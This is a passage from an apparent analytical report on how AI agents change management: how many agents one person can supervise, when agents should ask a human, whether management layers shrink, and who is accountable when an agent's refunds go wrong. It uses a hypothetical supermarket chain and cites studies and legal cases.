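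The chain could even hold budget meetings less often. It set budgets quarterly partly because the figures went out of date, and they no longer do. If the managers trusted the rules they agreed in June, they might find that two meetings a year were enough.

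## How many agents one person can supervise

If the chain held fewer budget meetings, its managers could spend the time saved supervising agents. The number of agents it could run would depend on how many each manager could supervise. If each of the twelve managers in the price review could supervise five, the chain could run 60 agents. At a hundred each, it could run 1,200, probably more than it could use. A low limit per manager would support the view that human steps set the pace or, if the chain ran more agents than its managers could follow, the view that review survives in name only. A high limit would make flat firms much more plausible.

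### The formula from robot supervision

Engineers who study how one operator can control several robots use a simple estimate:

number of agents = 1 + N/I

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long an agent can be left alone and how long each contact with it takes. Suppose an agent can work for 25 minutes before it needs a person, who then spends five minutes reading the result and giving the next instruction. While that agent works, the person has time for 25/5 = 5 others, so they can supervise six in total. Garicano's theory of managers uses much the same calculation, with workers' questions in place of agents' pauses.

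Supervising six agents works only if they stop one after another, at exactly the right times. In practice, several will stop at the same time, and then none will for a while. The table uses a standard formula for a mechanic who looks after several machines to show what happens if both times vary at random around the same averages.

| Agents | Agents working at any moment | Share of the person's time taken | Average wait for the person |
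|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 47% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 4.0 | 81% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 4.9 | 98% | 21 minutes |

When one person supervises six agents, only four are working on average, and an agent typically waits seven minutes for a five-minute contact with the person. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent and uses up nearly all the person's spare time. However many agents the person starts, no more than five can be working on average. This limit is the time an agent works between contacts (N) divided by the length of a contact (I).

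Switching between agents lowers the number further. A manager who turns from coffee prices to a freezer contract needs time to remember where things stood. If that takes three minutes, each contact takes eight, and the formula gives four agents instead of six. The formula also assumes that a manager works as well in the last hour of the day as in the first. Air traffic controllers usually work for at most two hours without a break, according to Mediafax's *Noua obsesie din Silicon Valley*.

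The formula also doesn't account for mistakes. A manager who skims each result in one minute could handle 1 + 25/1 = 26 agents, and would look four times as productive as a colleague who reads them properly. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, so a careful manager may start skimming too.

N, the time an agent can work unattended, is hard to estimate because it depends on the task and on how much the firm trusts the agent. The Decoder reports that the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 by January 2026. If N is 45 minutes and each contact takes five, the formula gives ten agents per person. At the median turn of about 45 seconds, it gives barely more than one. Neither turn length measures N exactly, since an agent may stop because it has finished rather than because it needs help. Longer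 runs also leave more to check, which can lengthen each contact (I). If N and I both double, the number of agents stays the same.

### How many agents people run now

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to count how many agents people run at once in Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. It covers people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's staff. Two agents counted as simultaneous if their turns, in separate threads, overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

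More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67% of business users and 64% of personal users never ran more than one agent at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. By contrast, only 11% of OpenAI's staff stuck to one agent at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

These are weekly peaks, so someone who ran three agents at once for a minute counts the same as someone who did so all week. Running times give a better idea of a normal day. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, so many of those hours must have passed while the person was asleep.

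All the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors, and they say that OpenAI isn't typical. Its staff have no limits on use and know the product well. Among business users active on Codex or ChatGPT over 28 days, only 17% tried Codex. The study also didn't measure whether people who ran five agents caught the agents' mistakes, so it can't show that anyone can supervise five.

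Engineers who run agents in parallel tend to put the practical limit at about five, after which things become chaotic, according to Mediafax's account of a Wall Street Journal article. That is close to the six in the formula's example, but I wouldn't read much into the match, since the formula can give almost any answer depending on the values chosen for N and I.

The tasks people hand over are also getting longer. In a small sample of personal accounts, 2% of users in December 2025 gave Codex at least one job that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 26%. Longer jobs raise the number of agents one person can supervise, but someone still has to judge the equivalent of a day's work at the end of each job.

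### Anthropic's staff and their waiting agents

Anthropic runs agents more extensively than most firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how this changed its employees' work, using staff records, usage data, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that human staff worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

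The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. They found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. A person using a single agent could produce this figure, so it doesn't by itself show that people are running too many agents. If an agent works for 45 seconds and its user takes three minutes to read the answer and type a reply, the agent has waited for 80% of the time.

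Leaving agents idle may not matter much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A firm pays mostly for the computing an agent does, so an idle agent costs little unless somebody needs its result. The chain loses nothing, for example, if an agent working on next month's coffee prices waits until after lunch.

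Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff about half the working week. The share of sessions used for "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

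Output at Anthropic also rose between December 2025 and May 2026. Code commits per engineer increased about fivefold, contracts per legal employee about threefold and invoices per accounts payable employee by 40%, Financial Express reports. Anthropic therefore got more done despite the shortage of attention, though more code isn't necessarily better. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the agents, and the company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The study can't separate the effects of agents from the effects of that growth.

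### Mental overload

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies about the strain of using AI, and BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises their *Harvard Business Review* article. They call the mental fatigue from using AI tools too much or monitoring them constantly "AI brain fry". Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

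Workers who did a lot of overseeing reported 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those who did little, according to the news summary site Particle News. Those with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors. People felt more productive as they went from one tool to two and then to three, but less productive with more than three.

The survey does not show that three is the limit on how many agents one person can supervise, because it counted tools, and a single tool can run a dozen agents. It also compared different people at one moment, so somebody with five tools may simply have more work, and the error figures are self-reported. The result is still consistent with the formula leaving out switching costs, since every extra tool is one more thing to switch to.

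The survey also provides little evidence about managers. According to ITPro, around 9% of people in management and leadership reported brain fry, compared with 18% in software development and 26% in marketing. Managers may cope better, or they may not yet be the ones supervising the agents.

Gaps between contacts may not bring much relief either. In an eight-month study of about 200 employees at an American technology company, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Berkeley Haas business school found that AI tools made work more intense. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* reports that staff took on tasks outside their jobs and slipped in a "quick last prompt" before a break. The study's findings are preliminary and come from a single firm. But a supervisor of six agents has only 19% of the day free, in short periods of unpredictable length, and could easily fill them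 with a seventh agent.

### When an agent should ask

A firm can get more from its supervisors' attention if agents ask fewer unnecessary questions and supervisors answer the rest in a better order. One Anthropic engineer compared supervising agents to minding several children who each bring their worries with equal urgency (Infobae, *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes*, 2026). *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out mathematically what agents should do instead.

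In their model, each agent lacks a fact it needs for its task. For example, an agent buying freezers for the chain might not know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each short period of time, the agent can search old records for the date or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits for an answer. The manager is free only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. If the agent finds the date first, it withdraws the question.

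Each period of delay adds a penalty, which is larger for urgent tasks, and so does each search, interruption and answer. A central program tracks all the agents and chooses their actions, and which question the manager answers, to minimise the expected total penalty.

Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile, because it becomes more likely that the date the agent is looking for was never written down. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the date is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point the agent should stop looking and ask.

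An agent with other work to do should often ask its manager sooner, because it can get on with that work, such as comparing prices, while it waits for the answer. Searching for the answer itself would hold that work up. In one of the researchers' examples, giving the agent one extra piece of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer a question from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is behaving as well as it can. A firm that judged its agents by how seldom they asked would therefore push some of them into wasteful searching.

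### Why a simple ranking fails

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer alone is always best for ordering the questions, if the manager takes the highest score first. The proof uses a small example, to which this report adds the purchases.

The coffee agent's task has a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of settling its question. The carrier bag agent's task has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance of settling its question. The freezer agent's task has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager knows the answer to its question. The manager is always free, and searches and questions cost very little. The table shows the expected total cost.

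| Questions waiting | Answer coffee first | Answer bags first | Answer freezers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and bags | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| Coffee, bags and freezers | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

If only the coffee and bag questions are waiting, the manager should answer the coffee question first because it is urgent. If the freezer question is also waiting, the manager should start with the bags. The coffee agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the manager can turn to the freezers in the next period. If the manager starts with coffee instead, the bags and the freezers will probably both still need an answer. The coffee and bag agents' own situations are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each agent's own situation can't give the right order in both.

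The paper's own method calculates, for every pair of tasks, how much extra delay the two cause each other by sharing one manager, weighted by urgency. If the manager is free half the time and two agents with urgency weights of 4 and 1 both need an answer, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. At a weight of 1, that gives a weighted delay of 2. The program adds up these weighted delays when it compares possible plans.

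In tests on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It was 18% lower than if the agents always asked and the manager took the most urgent question first; 29% lower than if each agent worked until it was stuck, searched once and then asked; and 31% lower than if agents always asked in random order.

Most of that saving comes from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. A version that made those choices as if every agent had its own manager cost only about 1% more than the full method. The gap widened with more agents, and with 48 tasks the full method cost 12% less. A simple ranking therefore does little harm when a manager has four agents, but a firm with dozens of agents per manager has more reason to coordinate their questions.

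Wang and colleagues also ran a purchasing test with language-model agents. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver by a deadline it wasn't told. Each search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as outdated drafts. The test covered four settings, with ten sets of four purchases in each. The agents made all 640 choices correctly. When the manager was free only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method cost 11% less on average than the version that ignored sharing, though the savings varied widely between sets. When the manager was always free and searches were expensive, it saved nothing, because the best plan was to ask the manager.

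The "manager" in this test was a script that always answered correctly and never tired. The model assumes the same, so it can show how to use a person's attention but not how long that attention lasts. Agents in the model also can't act on a guess, which real agents often do.

### What should reach a manager

It is often better for an agent to guess than to ask its manager. If a manager's time is worth $60 an hour, a five-minute question costs $5. Suppose an agent's guess is right 80% of the time. If a wrong guess costs $20 to fix, guessing costs $4 on average, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess costs $2,000 to fix, guessing costs $400 on average, so the agent should ask. An agent should therefore ask only when it can't find the answer in the records and a mistake would be expensive.

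A manager deciding which question to answer first should also consider how long each answer takes. Suppose one question costs the chain $40 for every hour it waits and takes half an hour to answer, while another costs $20 an hour and takes five minutes. The total cost of delay is about $32 if the manager starts with the more urgent question but $25 if they start with the quicker one, so starting with the most urgent question isn't always best.

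It may also help managers to answer agents' questions in batches. If each interruption adds three minutes of getting back to other work, twelve five-minute questions take 96 minutes when spread over the day and 66 minutes when answered in two sittings. Agents might then wait up to four hours for an answer, which is fine for a question about next month's prices but too long for one about a rival's weekend sale, so they would need a way to interrupt the manager with a few kinds of question.

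A category manager could spare about two half-hour sittings a day at most. That is enough time for six agents that each need five minutes per sitting, but they would stay busy only if each could work alone for about four hours at a stretch. If the agents needed a person every 25 minutes, the same twelve contacts would support only five hours of agents' work a day, less than one agent working full time. The chain would therefore gain more from extending the time agents can safely work alone, through limits in the till software and automatic checks, than from asking managers to answer faster.

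If eight category managers each spent even an hour a day supervising agents, the total would be about 160 hours a month, compared with the 12 they now spend on the price list and the 100 that the whole pricing round takes. The agents would have to do much more than set prices to justify that time, and the managers would have less time to visit suppliers, meet with staff and think about what to sell.

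## Whether layers of management disappear

Managers oversee any agents they take on in addition to the people who already report to them. American managers have more direct reports than they did ten years ago, and many writers attribute the increase to AI. If AI is the cause, firms should already be losing layers of management.

### Larger teams for a few managers

The most quoted figures come from the polling company Gallup. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The median stayed at five or six. Two-thirds of managers lead fewer than ten people, and 13% lead 25 or more.

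Those very large teams raise the average. If managers with fewer than five people have three on average, those with five to nine have seven, and those with 10 to 24 have 15, then the other 13% must lead about 44 people each, and their teams would include nearly half of all employees. Harter attributes the 2025 increase largely to a two-point rise in the share of managers with teams this large. So most managers' teams have hardly changed in size, but more employees share a manager with dozens of others.

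AI agents can't have caused most of this increase. Gallup's average has risen by nearly 50% since 2013, so it started at a little over eight. About two-thirds of the increase had therefore happened by 2024, before firms had agents that could do much of a manager's work. Even in 2025, only 27% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents in any function. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The megamanager era* that the data suggest AI is "both the cause and justification" of wider spans, but gives no figures that separate the effect of AI from that of cost cutting. Lichtenberg also writes that the average has nearly doubled since 2013, which Gallup's figures contradict.

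Cost cutting is a simpler explanation than AI for the loss of management layers. The technology publisher O'Reilly says layers of management grew rapidly during the hiring sprees of 2021 and 2022, and technology companies have been cutting them since late 2022. In a Korn Ferry survey cited by Goldman, about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers the previous year, though they may not know why.

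There may also be a limit to how wide these spans can get. Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who had received meaningful feedback from their manager in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the others. It recommends 15 to 30 minutes per person per week, which is three to six hours for a team of 12. Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees per manager, according to Lichtenberg, so the same feedback would take 12.5 to 25 hours. The typical manager also spends 40% of the week, or 16 hours, on their own work. At 30 minutes per person, feedback and that work would fill a 40-hour week. Gallup's figures don't prove that feedback causes engagement, because engaged employees may be more inclined to call a conversation meaningful. Gallup also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools for choosing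 and coaching managers.

### Firms that invested in AI

Studies that compare firms with more and less AI are better evidence than national averages. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, used résumés and job advertisements to follow American public companies from 2010 to 2018. They left out technology companies, which tend to build AI tools as well as use them, and measured investment by the share of a firm's staff with AI skills. In firms where that share grew by one standard deviation more, the share of junior staff rose by 1.6%, while the share of middle managers fell by 0.8% and the share of senior managers by 0.7%. These changes add up to almost zero, so they are probably percentage points of the workforce. In a firm that stayed at 1,000 people, that would mean 15 fewer managers after eight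 years.

But firms that invested in AI also grew, so a smaller share of middle managers need not mean fewer of them. If a firm of 1,000 people grew by 10% while the share of middle managers fell from 20% to 19.2%, their number would rise from 200 to about 211.

There is some evidence that AI caused the shift. A firm's earlier mix of junior, middle and senior staff didn't predict how much it would invest, so the result isn't just due to flat firms investing more in AI. Excluding AI specialists made little difference. The result also held when the researchers used only the part of each firm's investment that came from the supply of AI-skilled workers, although this test works only if that supply affects hierarchy only through AI investment. The larger problem is that the AI of 2010 to 2018 mostly made predictions and did few of the things agents do now, such as writing status reports.

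*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), a study of more than 3,100 public firms. Ewens and Giroud found no organisational charts in the company filings and websites they searched, so they inferred layers from the résumés of 7 million employees. If people often move from one job to another but seldom back, the second job ranks higher, and if they move both ways, the two jobs belong to the same layer. Firms had ten layers on average. Another version of the paper, using 18.1 million résumés, puts the average at six, so the count depends heavily on the data and method.

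The method also measures steps in a career, which may differ from who reports to whom. At the investment bank Jefferies, most associates were in the eighth layer when the researchers looked at the whole firm, but in the third when they looked only at bankers. If a firm removed a level of reporting without changing any job titles, these data might not show it.

Ewens and Giroud's test of AI covers 1,491 firms between 2016 and 2023. Firms tended to have fewer layers after AI took up a larger share of their job advertisements, but the difference is small. If that share is measured as a fraction between 0 and 1, a rise of one percentage point goes with 0.6% fewer layers. For a firm with ten layers, that is 0.06 of a layer, so a rise of about 17 points would go with one layer fewer. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.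 Ewens and Giroud call the test under-powered because a firm's number of layers seldom changes much.

The test also can't show what caused the change. A new chief executive who wanted both AI and fewer managers would produce the same pattern. Firms that faced greater competitive threats in their product markets also had flatter hierarchies. Ordinary software can have a similar effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, which covers 3,017 public firms, found that firms had fewer managers per non-manager after they adopted software for sharing and coordinating tasks.

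The most recent support for the view that firms become flatter comes from startups. *AI-Native Firms* compares American startups built around AI with others in the same industry that started at about the same time. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, their share of managers was about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them about the same. But smaller firms need fewer managers anyway, and these firms never had the layers that an older company would have to remove. Their share of entry-level workers was also about 15% lower, whereas Babina and colleagues found that AI was associated with more junior staff.

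### How far spans can widen

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* sets out a model in which AI widens spans only up to a limit. Each subordinate takes up a share *c* of a manager's time, so the span is 1/*c*. AI reduces this share, but part of it, *f*, always remains:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + A)

Here c₀ is the share before AI, and A grows with the firm's investment in AI. Suppose each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time before AI, and AI cannot reduce this below 4%. The table shows the results for a firm with 10,000 workers and counts the chief executive as a layer.

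| A | Manager's time per subordinate | Span | Managers | Layers of managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 1,111 | 4 |
| 1 | 7% | 14 | 754 | 4 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 | 528 | 4 |
| No limit | 4% | 25 | 417 | 3 |

The span can never exceed 25. Without the 4%, it would be 60 when A is 5. The firm loses more than half its managers before it loses a layer, because three layers are enough for 10,000 workers only once the span reaches about 21.5. Counting layers can therefore miss a large cut in managers.

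The model assumes that managers only supervise. If they spent 40% of their time on their own work, as Gallup's typical manager does, the span of control would start at six and rise no higher than 15.

The time that AI cannot save the manager is spent on important decisions that a firm can't easily test first. In the supermarket chain, a manager would still have to decide whether to drop a supplier. But agents could test several new prices in a few shops and pick the best, which would take little of the manager's time. So a firm that found more ways to test decisions easily would raise the limit.

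Nobody has measured how large this part is, and the 4% here is only an illustration. The paper cites a test of AI models on choices in software and research projects. They chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would not appear until after much more work. This suggests that AI is weak at the decisions the model leaves to people. But the test didn't involve managers, and the limit may not be permanent, because training and advice from earlier attempts improved the AI models' results.

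### When AI gives managers more to check

In the bounded-span model, AI's only effect is to save managers time. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, AI also makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so somebody has to check its work. This model has workers, who can solve problems up to a certain difficulty, and experts, who can solve any problem and represent middle managers.

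In the version closest to the flat firm, AI answers the questions that workers would have taken to a manager. In the example based on Garicano's theory of managers as problem-solvers, such an agent raised the number of workers per manager from six to 15, but nobody checked its answers. In this version, a manager checks every piece of work done with AI guidance.

Suppose each problem takes a worker an hour. A manager needs 48 minutes to answer a worker's question and 18 to check a piece of AI-guided work. One AI answer in ten is wrong, and correcting it takes the manager another 48 minutes. With the wages from one of the paper's illustrations, which are higher for more knowledgeable workers, a firm without AI does best to hire people who can solve 65 problems in 100 alone. Once it has AI, it does best to hire lower-paid people who can solve 31. The table shows what then happens to 100 problems.

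| Hardest problems AI can guide | Workers solve alone | AI guides, manager checks | Manager answers | Manager's hours | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65 | – | 35 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Up to the 60th | 31 | 29 | 40 | 43 | 2.3 |
| Up to the 80th | 31 | 49 | 20 | 35 | 2.9 |
| Up to the 96th | 31 | 65 | 4 | 28 | 3.6 |

The span falls by about a third when the firm brings in an AI that can handle 60 of the problems, and returns to its old level only when AI can guide 96 of them. The firm still gains, because it saves more on workers' wages than it spends on extra managers. With the AI that handles 60 problems, its total wage bill is about 5% lower than before. With AI that could guide 80 of the problems, keeping the better-trained workers would have raised the span to 4.6, but at a higher total cost.

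This result assumes that managers check everything. If they checked only one in five pieces of AI-guided work in the 80 row, they would need 20 hours instead of 35, and the span would rise to about five. But about four of the 100 problems would go out with mistakes that nobody had looked for.

The span also dips when AI does the easiest work by itself and the workers check it, because the firm then needs fewer workers while managers still get the hard questions. But with the values in another of the paper's illustrations and an error rate of 25%, the span falls only from 3.4 to 3.3 by the time AI does half the work, then rises to 6.8 when AI does 80% of it. By then, the workers must know enough to check difficult work, so they need little help.

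The researchers advise firms against cutting managers before AI is good enough, because checking and difficult questions would pile up just as they became more important. Their model has only two levels and uses no data from firms, so it can't predict how long the dip would last. But it does give a reason why a firm could need more managers after adopting AI, even if it ends up flatter.

### What managers now spend their time on

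The best causal evidence on management tasks comes from open-source software, where the people who maintain a project write code and also sort users' requests and review other people's contributions. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied what happened when GitHub gave some of these maintainers free access to its AI tool Copilot in 2022. GitHub used an internal ranking to decide who qualified. Developers just above and just below the cut-off were much alike, so a sudden difference between their work is probably due to Copilot.

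The researchers followed 187,489 developers week by week for two years. Those who got free access spent a larger share of their activity on coding and a smaller share on project management. They also worked alone more and with others less. The shift was larger among less able developers and similar for employees and volunteers.

In theory, a tool that makes coding easier could either lead people to code more and manage less, or produce so much code that they have more to manage. Copilot, which at that time mostly suggested the next lines, evidently led the people who got it to code more and manage less. Agents that submit finished work may give people more to manage. At Anthropic, the share of sessions used for monitoring agents and similar work roughly doubled in the months to spring 2026.

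Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies, because people who need less help need less coordination. They didn't observe any hierarchies, though, and volunteers spending less time answering users' requests doesn't show that firms need fewer managers.

Managers in software companies report more work. O'Reilly cites a 2026 LeadDev survey of 600 engineering leaders, just over half of whom managed engineers or other managers. In the past year, 63% had taken on a wider area of responsibility, 29% had more people reporting to them and 22% had more teams. They most often reported spending more time on technical strategy and decisions about how systems should fit together. O'Reilly concludes that the manager's job isn't shrinking. But a survey of current leaders leaves out managers who lost their jobs, so the number of managers could be falling even as the remaining jobs grow.

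### Whether running agents counts as management

Many firms grade and pay managers partly by how many people they manage. In the Financial Times column in The Irish Times, human resources executives discussed what should happen when agents replace some of those people. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the supply chain software company Altana, said firms would have to rethink pay. She said one could argue that if everyone in a company manages agents, everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid accordingly.

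Like a manager, a person who runs agents has to set goals, judge results and give feedback. But they don't have to hire the agents, settle their quarrels or help them through a bad year. And if everyone received a manager's job grade, the grade would no longer help a firm decide whom to pay more.

Paying managers by the number of agents they run would not work, because anybody can start 50 agents in a few minutes. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* assumes that managers' pay rises with the size of their team, and with its illustrative values, a manager with a team twice as large earns 57% more. A firm that applied such a rule to agents would pay people to run agents it didn't need. It would do better to base pay on how much the decisions are worth and how hard they are to check.

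Counting only people causes the opposite problem. If the chain's drinks manager has ten staff and could replace five with agents, a grade based on headcount gives the manager a reason not to. This could keep teams and layers in place long after agents could do the work. Everyone the columnist spoke to thought existing managers who halved their staff and used several dozen agents would keep their pay, partly because they would have saved the company money. Existing managers would then have no such reason to keep staff, but it is still unclear what firms will pay the next person in the job.

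### What is established about layers

The average number of people reporting to each manager in America has risen, mainly because a minority of managers have very large teams, and most of the increase came before AI agents. At firms that invested in an earlier kind of AI, managers made up a slightly smaller share of the workforce several years later, and there is reasonable evidence that AI contributed. The link between AI and the number of layers is weaker, and the effect is close to zero for most plausible changes in AI hiring. The claim that agents are now removing layers still rests on companies' own announcements.

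Fewer layers would not necessarily be better for a firm. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers were more profitable, had steadier share prices, promoted more people from within and kept their staff longer, although they also had higher overheads. Flatter firms did better during the Covid shock. These are correlations, and profitable firms may simply be able to afford more managers.

Good data on how agents have affected hierarchies will take some time to arrive. Babina and colleagues had résumés collected in July 2021 but used the data only up to 2018, because people are slow to update their résumés. With a similar delay, résumés would not give a reliable picture of 2026 until about 2029.

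## Who answers for a decision that no person made

Companies with fewer managers have fewer people to answer for mistakes. Suppose the supermarket chain lets an agent refund online orders that never arrive, up to $50 each, without approval. On a normal night it makes 400 refunds averaging $12, or $4,800 in total. At ten o'clock one evening, the delivery company changes the code that marks an order as delivered. The agent doesn't recognise the new code, so it treats delivered orders as missing and starts refunding them. By the time the customer service manager logs on at six the next morning and switches it off, it has made 6,000 wrong refunds, each within the $50 limit. They average $40 and cost the chain $240,000.

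### What each person owed

The analyst who chose the $50 limit owed the chain one that accounted for the ways the agent could fail, including many small refunds that add up. The analyst had also proposed a cap of $20,000 a night, which would have stopped the agent after about 40 minutes, but the software team needed three weeks to build it.

The organisational chart lists the customer service manager as the agent's supervisor, and the manager checks 50 refunds every Friday. The manager was responsible to the chain for checking carefully and responding quickly to warnings. But the fault was only eight hours old, and the only automatic alert went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. The manager could have asked who read the mailbox, but had no budget for night staff.

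The chief operating officer launched the agent before the cap was ready. Waiting would have meant paying people to handle refunds for 21 more nights, at about 20 hours a night and $25 an hour, or $10,500. If the chance of a $240,000 failure in those three weeks was below about 4%, launching had the lower expected cost. So the size of the loss doesn't show that the decision was careless. It was careless if the officer never asked what could go wrong, or overlooked the option of running the agent only in office hours.

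The board had a duty to the chain to have a way of learning about serious risks. Nobody expects directors to set refund limits, and a loss of $240,000 wouldn't ruin this chain. The directors would bear more responsibility if agents also set prices and paid suppliers, and they had never received a report on any of it.

### Three meanings of accountability

People call someone accountable when that person can explain a decision, bears its consequences, or had the power to prevent it. In the monthly price round, one category manager could be accountable in all three senses, because they read the proposal, could refuse it and had to defend the month's sales. With the refunds, the three senses no longer all apply to the same person.

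| | Can explain the refunds | Bears the consequences | Could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Knows the limit, not the new code | Perhaps a poor review | Partly, and proposed the cap |
| Customer service manager | Only after reading the log | Angry customers, perhaps a warning | Hardly |
| Chief operating officer | Knows why there was no cap | Perhaps a smaller bonus | Yes |
| Board | No | Little | Only by asking for reports |
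| Agent | Its log lists each step | None | By asking before it paid |

Speed causes much of this problem. A category manager has a day to reject a price, but the agent settles a refund in seconds, so people can prevent a bad refund only by acting weeks earlier, before they know what will go wrong. By the time something does, the analyst may have left. The agent can write a fluent explanation of any refund, but it may not give the real cause. An investigator needs the code the agent received, the limit in force that night and the name of whoever approved that limit.

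### The moral crumple zone

The customer service manager is the obvious person to blame, but had little control. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

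One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

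The usual reply to Elish is that operators often do have some control. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and an operator who can never be at fault has less reason to pay attention. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), reported in *Accountability and automation bias*, supports the point about attention. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes, and those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Managers can also feel too little responsibility, as they did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues when an "AI employee" had written the drafts.

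Both points hold if people are blamed only for what they could control. Vasquez could have looked up, but the customer service manager was asleep, off duty and had no night team. The chain would therefore learn nothing from giving the manager a warning, and the mailbox would still go unread.

### What the chain owes its customers

Outsiders can hold a company to what its software tells them, whoever takes the blame inside the company. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

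Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

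The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot could only give information, not make payments. The ruling also depended on Moffatt having relied on the answer when buying the tickets. Most of the chain's 6,000 customers had received their groceries and knew the refund was a mistake, so the chain could reasonably ask for the money back. A customer who read the email before the van arrived and bought a second dinner elsewhere would have a better argument for keeping some of the refund.

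The company that supplies the software may also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday for discrimination over software that employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge didn't decide whether the software discriminated. If courts accept the theory, suppliers could share liability for some decisions, but employers would not escape liability by delegating to software.

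### Legal duties to oversee

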